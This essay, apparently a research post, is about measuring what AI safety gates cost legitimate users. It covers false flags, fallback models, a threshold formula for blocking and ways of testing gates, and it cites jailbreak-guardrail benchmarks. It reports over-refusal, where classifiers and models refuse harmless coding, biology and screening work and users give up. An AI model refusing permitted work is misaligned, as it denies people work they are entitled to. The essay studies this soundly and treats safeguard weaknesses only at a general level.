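The flag rate is 5% in every row, but refusing costs more than five times as much as using the better fallback model. A developer who switched from the better fallback model to the worse one would nearly triple the cost without changing the gate's error rate.

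As with flag rates, an average can hide a large loss, so the developer has to calculate the loss separately for each kind of task. Suppose the gate flags 100 of 9,000 office tasks and 400 of 1,000 biology tasks. If the fallback model succeeds on 78% of the flagged office tasks and 55% of the flagged biology tasks, users lose 2 office successes and 100 biology successes. The success rate falls by ten percentage points in biology but by only about one overall.

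*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested safety classifiers on AI agents that control a physical or simulated body, and its results can be used to check the formula. One agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks with no classifier. A classifier called EMBGuard, which read the agent's plans, wrongly flagged 26.76% of safe tasks. If the agent would have completed the flagged tasks at its usual rate, and every flag ended a task, completion should have fallen by 16.6 percentage points. It fell by 16.7. When EMBGuard also received the view from the agent's camera, it wrongly flagged 18.12% of safe tasks, and the predicted and actual drops were both 11.2 points.

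Llama Guard, used at an earlier stage, flagged only 2.68% of safe tasks. The same calculation predicts a loss of 1.7 points, but the actual loss was 2.7. The larger loss would make sense if the agent could have completed nearly every task that Llama Guard stopped, though a gap this small could also be chance. The formula requires the full model's success rate on the flagged tasks, which may differ from its average.

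Some flags do not stop an agent from completing its task. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with and without the security restrictions that companies often impose on software. Safety systems run by the models' providers refused requests in 98 trials. OpenAI's system interrupted GPT-5.6 Sol in 43 of them, but the Codex software tried again, and 25 of those trials ran to the end, 23 of them successfully. In the other 55 trials, which used Anthropic's models, the refusal ended the trial.

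The refusals ended 73 trials, and 70 of those counted as failures. The security restrictions had already made 19 of the 70 impossible, so the refusals prevented at most 51 successes. These counts exclude Fable 5's fallbacks to Opus 4.8, which were much more common. Opus 4.8 answered at least one request in 27.6% of Fable's trials, and Davidovich and colleagues did not estimate how many successes these fallbacks prevented.

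### Time, retries and abandoned work

Suppose each finished task saves the user an hour. With the better fallback model, users lose 75 hours from the 75 lost successes. If the gate also adds two seconds to each of the 10,000 tasks, they lose another 5.6 hours. If they spend ten minutes rewording or restarting each of the 500 flagged tasks, they lose another 83 hours, more than they lose from the failures. The ten minutes count as lost time even when the retry works, and the eventual success counts toward *b*.

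Measuring speed alone can make a gate look better than it is. Nearly all the classifiers in the test on embodied agents slowed the agent down. The exception was Llama Guard, which cut the average time to 91% of normal when it checked the agent's plans. But it also wrongly flagged 18.39% of safe tasks, and the agent may have finished sooner because so many tasks stopped early.

Some users leave after a refusal instead of retrying. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) estimated the effect of refusals on whether users continue, using public chatbot logs. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Comparing what the two users do next shows the effect of the refusal, as long as the requests don't differ in some other way that affects whether people continue.

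Kireyev checked whether users sent another message after the first reply. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and log with enough data, users were 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to do so after a refusal. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 from March 2023.

Sending another message doesn't mean the user is making progress. In one log, GPT-3.5 Turbo's users appeared more likely to continue after a refusal, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a drop. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users who kept retrying. Users may also stop because they got a full answer and were satisfied. The method is still useful because a developer can run it on existing logs for about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations.

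Abandoned tasks lower *b*. If one in ten users with a flagged task left before trying the fallback model's answer, the loss in the first row of the table would rise from 75 successes to about 108.

### When blocking is worth the cost

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful. Let *B* be the benefit lost if the gate blocks a harmless request, and *H* the harm prevented if it blocks a harmful one. On average, blocking the request prevents harm of *pH* and loses a benefit of (1 − *p*)*B*. It is worthwhile when *pH* is larger than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

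*p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*)

If *B* and *H* are equal, the gate should block only requests that are more likely harmful than not. If *H* is 99 times *B*, the gate should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. About 99 of every 100 requests just above that threshold are harmless, but blocking the whole group is still worthwhile. A large *H* therefore justifies a wide safety margin even for an accurate classifier.

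*H* is very hard to estimate for rare disasters. Suppose an answer to a harmless request is worth $10, and one in a million answers to harmful requests leads to an attack that does $1 billion of damage. *H* is then $1,000 and the threshold is about 1%. If the chance is instead one in 10,000, *H* is $100,000 and the threshold is 0.01%. Two developers who used these two estimates but agreed on everything else would choose thresholds that differ by a factor of 100, and measuring their classifiers more accurately would not settle the disagreement.

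A good fallback model also justifies a wider margin. Suppose a successful task is worth $10 and blocking a harmful request prevents $150 of damage. Refusing a task with an 80% chance of success loses $8 on average, so the gate should refuse only above a 5% chance of harm. Sending the task to a fallback model with a 65% chance of success loses only $1.50 on average, which lowers the threshold to 1%. This assumes the fallback model doesn't help attackers. If it does, *H* is smaller and the threshold should be higher.

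*H* also shrinks if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, because the gate then prevents less harm. If nine in ten attackers would use another model, an *H* of $1,000 falls to $100, and with *B* at $10 the threshold rises from 1% to 9%. Harmless users can go elsewhere too, which lowers *B*. If *H* and *B* both fall to a tenth, the threshold stays the same, but the gate does a tenth as much good and a tenth as much damage.

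Anthropic used similar reasoning in its draft scale for jailbreak severity. In one hypothetical example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have given attackers a new capability, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak gets the lowest rating.

A gate can be worthwhile overall and still be too strict. In the first section's table, the gate at the lower threshold is better than no gate if *H* is more than about five times *B*. But compared with the higher threshold, it blocks about 23 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops, so it is the better choice only if *H* is more than about 23 times *B*. If *H* were ten times *B*, the developer should keep the gate and use the higher threshold.

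Ordinary accuracy scores don't include *B* and *H*, so they are a poor way to choose a threshold. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of a classifier called Jev, notes that the threshold with the best classification score may not be best for the whole system. Changing Jev's threshold had little effect on how many harmful prompts from the AdvBench benchmark got an answer, but a large effect on how many unsafe prompts from XSTest did, which Jev classified less confidently. A developer who tested only on AdvBench could conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

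A stricter rule may not be safer. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) compared rules for choosing which tool an AI agent should use, or whether it should do nothing. Making one rule more conservative cut successes from 57.9% to 37.6% of all tasks, while unsafe actions rose slightly, from 0.81% to 0.88%. Under the conservative rule, the agent did nothing in many situations because there was too little data about them, but the rule didn't reliably detect outdated approvals.

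### What to compare the gate with

A gate's effect on the number of completed tasks depends on what the developer would have done without it. In the 10,000-task example, suppose the full model succeeds on 80% of all tasks, and the better fallback model succeeds on 65% of the flagged tasks and 75% of the rest. With the gate, users complete 7,925 tasks.

| Alternative | Tasks completed | Effect of using the gate instead |
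|---|---|---|
| no gate | 8,000 | 75 lost |
| a narrower gate that flags 2% of tasks | 7,970 | 45 lost |
| a later release, with everyone on the fallback model until then | 7,450 | 475 gained |

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the June system card, the blogger thezvi compares Fable with a later release. He argues that the practical alternative to falling back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time.

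This supports the early release more strongly than it supports keeping the gate unchanged afterward. Once a developer has a better classifier ready, the alternative is a narrower gate, so the 475 extra successes no longer count in favor of the old one. The argument also assumes that the length of the delay was fixed. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch. If doing so earlier would have produced a more precise gate by June, the actual release should be compared with one on the same day with fewer false positives.

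Comparing the gated system with an ungated one shows the gate's full effect on harmless work, but the developer also needs to count the harm that the ungated model would do. The first row of the table leaves out this harm because all 10,000 tasks are harmless.

### Running a gate silently

The hardest thing to measure is how a flagged task would have turned out if the gate had let it through. One way to find out is a shadow deployment, in which the gate only logs what it would have blocked. Users finish their work on the full model, so the developer can see how often the flagged tasks succeed. Anthropic tested the gate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* this way for a month.

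*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) gives a smaller example, a monitor that checks an AI agent's output for signs of fabrication. On its first day of silent running, it wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten of the agent's sources shared. If the monitor had been active, it would have repeated the mistake every day. The developers fixed the problem that day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without flagging anything. That is good evidence that the fix worked, but it doesn't show that the monitor would catch a real fabrication.

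A silent run can't show how users or attackers would react to a block, or how well the fallback model would do. It also overcounts flags in long sessions, because it keeps logging them after the first flag, when a real gate might have ended the session. The main risk is that the full model answers harmful requests during the test, so a developer may need to keep an older gate switched on. The test then can't measure what happens to requests that the older gate blocks.

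### Replaying flagged tasks

A developer can also collect the tasks that a live gate flagged and rerun them on the full model in an isolated environment. Running the fallback model on the same tasks gives both *a* and *b*. Any harmful answers stay inside the company, which is less risky than letting users have them. The same-weights comparisons on Terminal-Bench came close to this design, but they used benchmark tasks, and Anthropic didn't publish separate results for the flagged tasks.

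Real tasks are harder to replay. A user's files may have changed, and nobody knows how the user would have replied to a different answer. The developer also has to decide where to restart. If an agent triggered the gate only after its first approach failed, restarting from the beginning gives the full model a chance to avoid that failure, which overstates how much the gate worsened the result. Restarting just before the gate was triggered avoids this.

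Replays also cover only the requests in the log. *False Floors* (2026) found that offline evaluations of safety routers failed when the mix of requests changed. If a gate has driven most biologists away, a replay of last month's flags will underestimate how much the gate hinders work in biology.

### Exempting some users at random

The most direct test would be to switch the gate off for a random half of a group of vetted users and compare how much work the two halves finish. The difference would include work lost to retries, delays and abandoned tasks as well as failures.

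The gate should still log its decisions for the exempt half, without acting on them. Detecting a drop in success from 80% to 65% on flagged tasks takes about 140 flagged tasks in each half, or 2,800 tasks per half at a 5% flag rate. Without those logs, the developer would have to compare all tasks, where the difference would be only 0.75 percentage points and detecting it would take about 45,000 tasks in each half. Both figures assume independent tasks, so a test in which each user contributes many tasks would need more.

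Developers already exempt some users from some safeguards, but they don't choose these users at random. In 2025, Anthropic said it manually checks organizations' legitimacy, compliance and information security before giving them models without certain classifiers. Its Cyber Verification Program normally requires participants to let the company keep their data, and by default it limits use to their own organization's work. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its services. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

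The people who apply to these exemption programs are probably those whom the gates hinder most, so comparing participants with everyone else would be misleading. A developer with more qualified applicants than places could admit them in random order and compare those already admitted with those still waiting. The result would apply to vetted professionals, whom the gates probably hinder more than they hinder the public. The risk is that someone dangerous passes the vetting or steals an exempt account.

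Payment companies have randomized individual decisions instead of users. The payment processor Stripe blocks payments that look fraudulent, but then never finds out whether they were, according to the description of a talk listed by PyData. In another talk about Stripe, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat proposed adding randomness to the live system to solve this problem.

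Suppose a company would normally block 1,000 payments but lets a random 50 through, and ten of those turn out to be legitimate. Each payment let through represents 20 of the 1,000, so the company can estimate that about 200 were legitimate. With such a small sample, the true number could be from about 110 to 330.

Random exemptions work less well for AI safety. The harm from a fraudulent payment is limited, but the harm from a single answer about a weapon might not be. A developer could let through only requests just above the threshold, but would learn nothing about those that scored higher. Stripe also finds out later which payments were fraudulent, because banks reverse many of them. The InfoQ transcript of another Stripe talk describes training a model to predict these reversals. An AI developer usually never learns what a user did with an answer, so random exemptions can measure *B*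 much better than *H*.

### Labeling a sample of flags

Reading a sample of flagged requests is the easiest way to estimate what share of flags are mistaken. If reviewers read 500 flagged requests and judge 400 harmless, about 80% of the flags are mistaken, give or take 3.5 points. Like any count of flags, this estimate doesn't show whether users finished their work. Reading users' conversations also puts their privacy at risk.

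Anthropic used a related method to test Fable 5.1's gates on defensive cybersecurity work, with a language model labeling the traffic. The traffic came from the older Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which helps because Fable's gates had not driven those users away. But people may give an older model easier work, which could make the measured block rate too low. The labeling model may also make the same mistakes as the gate, and some false positives would then be counted as correct blocks.

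The labeling model may even refuse to read the material. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen 200 stand-ins for biological sequences, half representing toxins and half harmless. Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the toxins and 18 of the harmless ones, so toxins made up only 26% of the sequences it screened, compared with half of the full set. If a developer used such a model to label flagged material and dropped the refusals, the gate would seem to make more mistakes than it does.

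User reports are another source of labels. thezvi quotes an Anthropic statement asking Fable users to report mistaken flags by clicking thumbs-down, sending feedback or filing an appeal. These reports can help a developer find mistakes to fix but, like public complaints, can't establish an error rate. Users with harmful requests are also unlikely to label them honestly.

### What a developer should report

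At a minimum, a developer should publish these figures for each major kind of task:

- the share of requests, sessions and whole tasks that the gate flags, with the typical length of a session
- the estimated share of flags on harmless requests, with deliberate blocks of dual-use work counted separately
- the success rate on flagged tasks for the full model and for what users actually get, including refusals
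- the added time and computing cost, how often users retry, and how many give up
- the share of harmful requests that get through, before and after any change to the gate
- how much the blocked help would add to what attackers can already get elsewhere

The developer should also state which alternative it compared the gate with, the test dates, the versions of the gate and fallback model, and how many tasks each figure is based on. Counterfactual Tool Ranking reports some of this in one table, which gives the share of tasks on which each rule acted, successes and unsafe actions as shares of all tasks, and the cost per success.

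Publishing detailed rates of missed harmful requests could help attackers find the subject where the safeguards are weakest. A developer could share those rates only with an outside evaluator and still publish full data on how the safeguards negatively affect harmless users.
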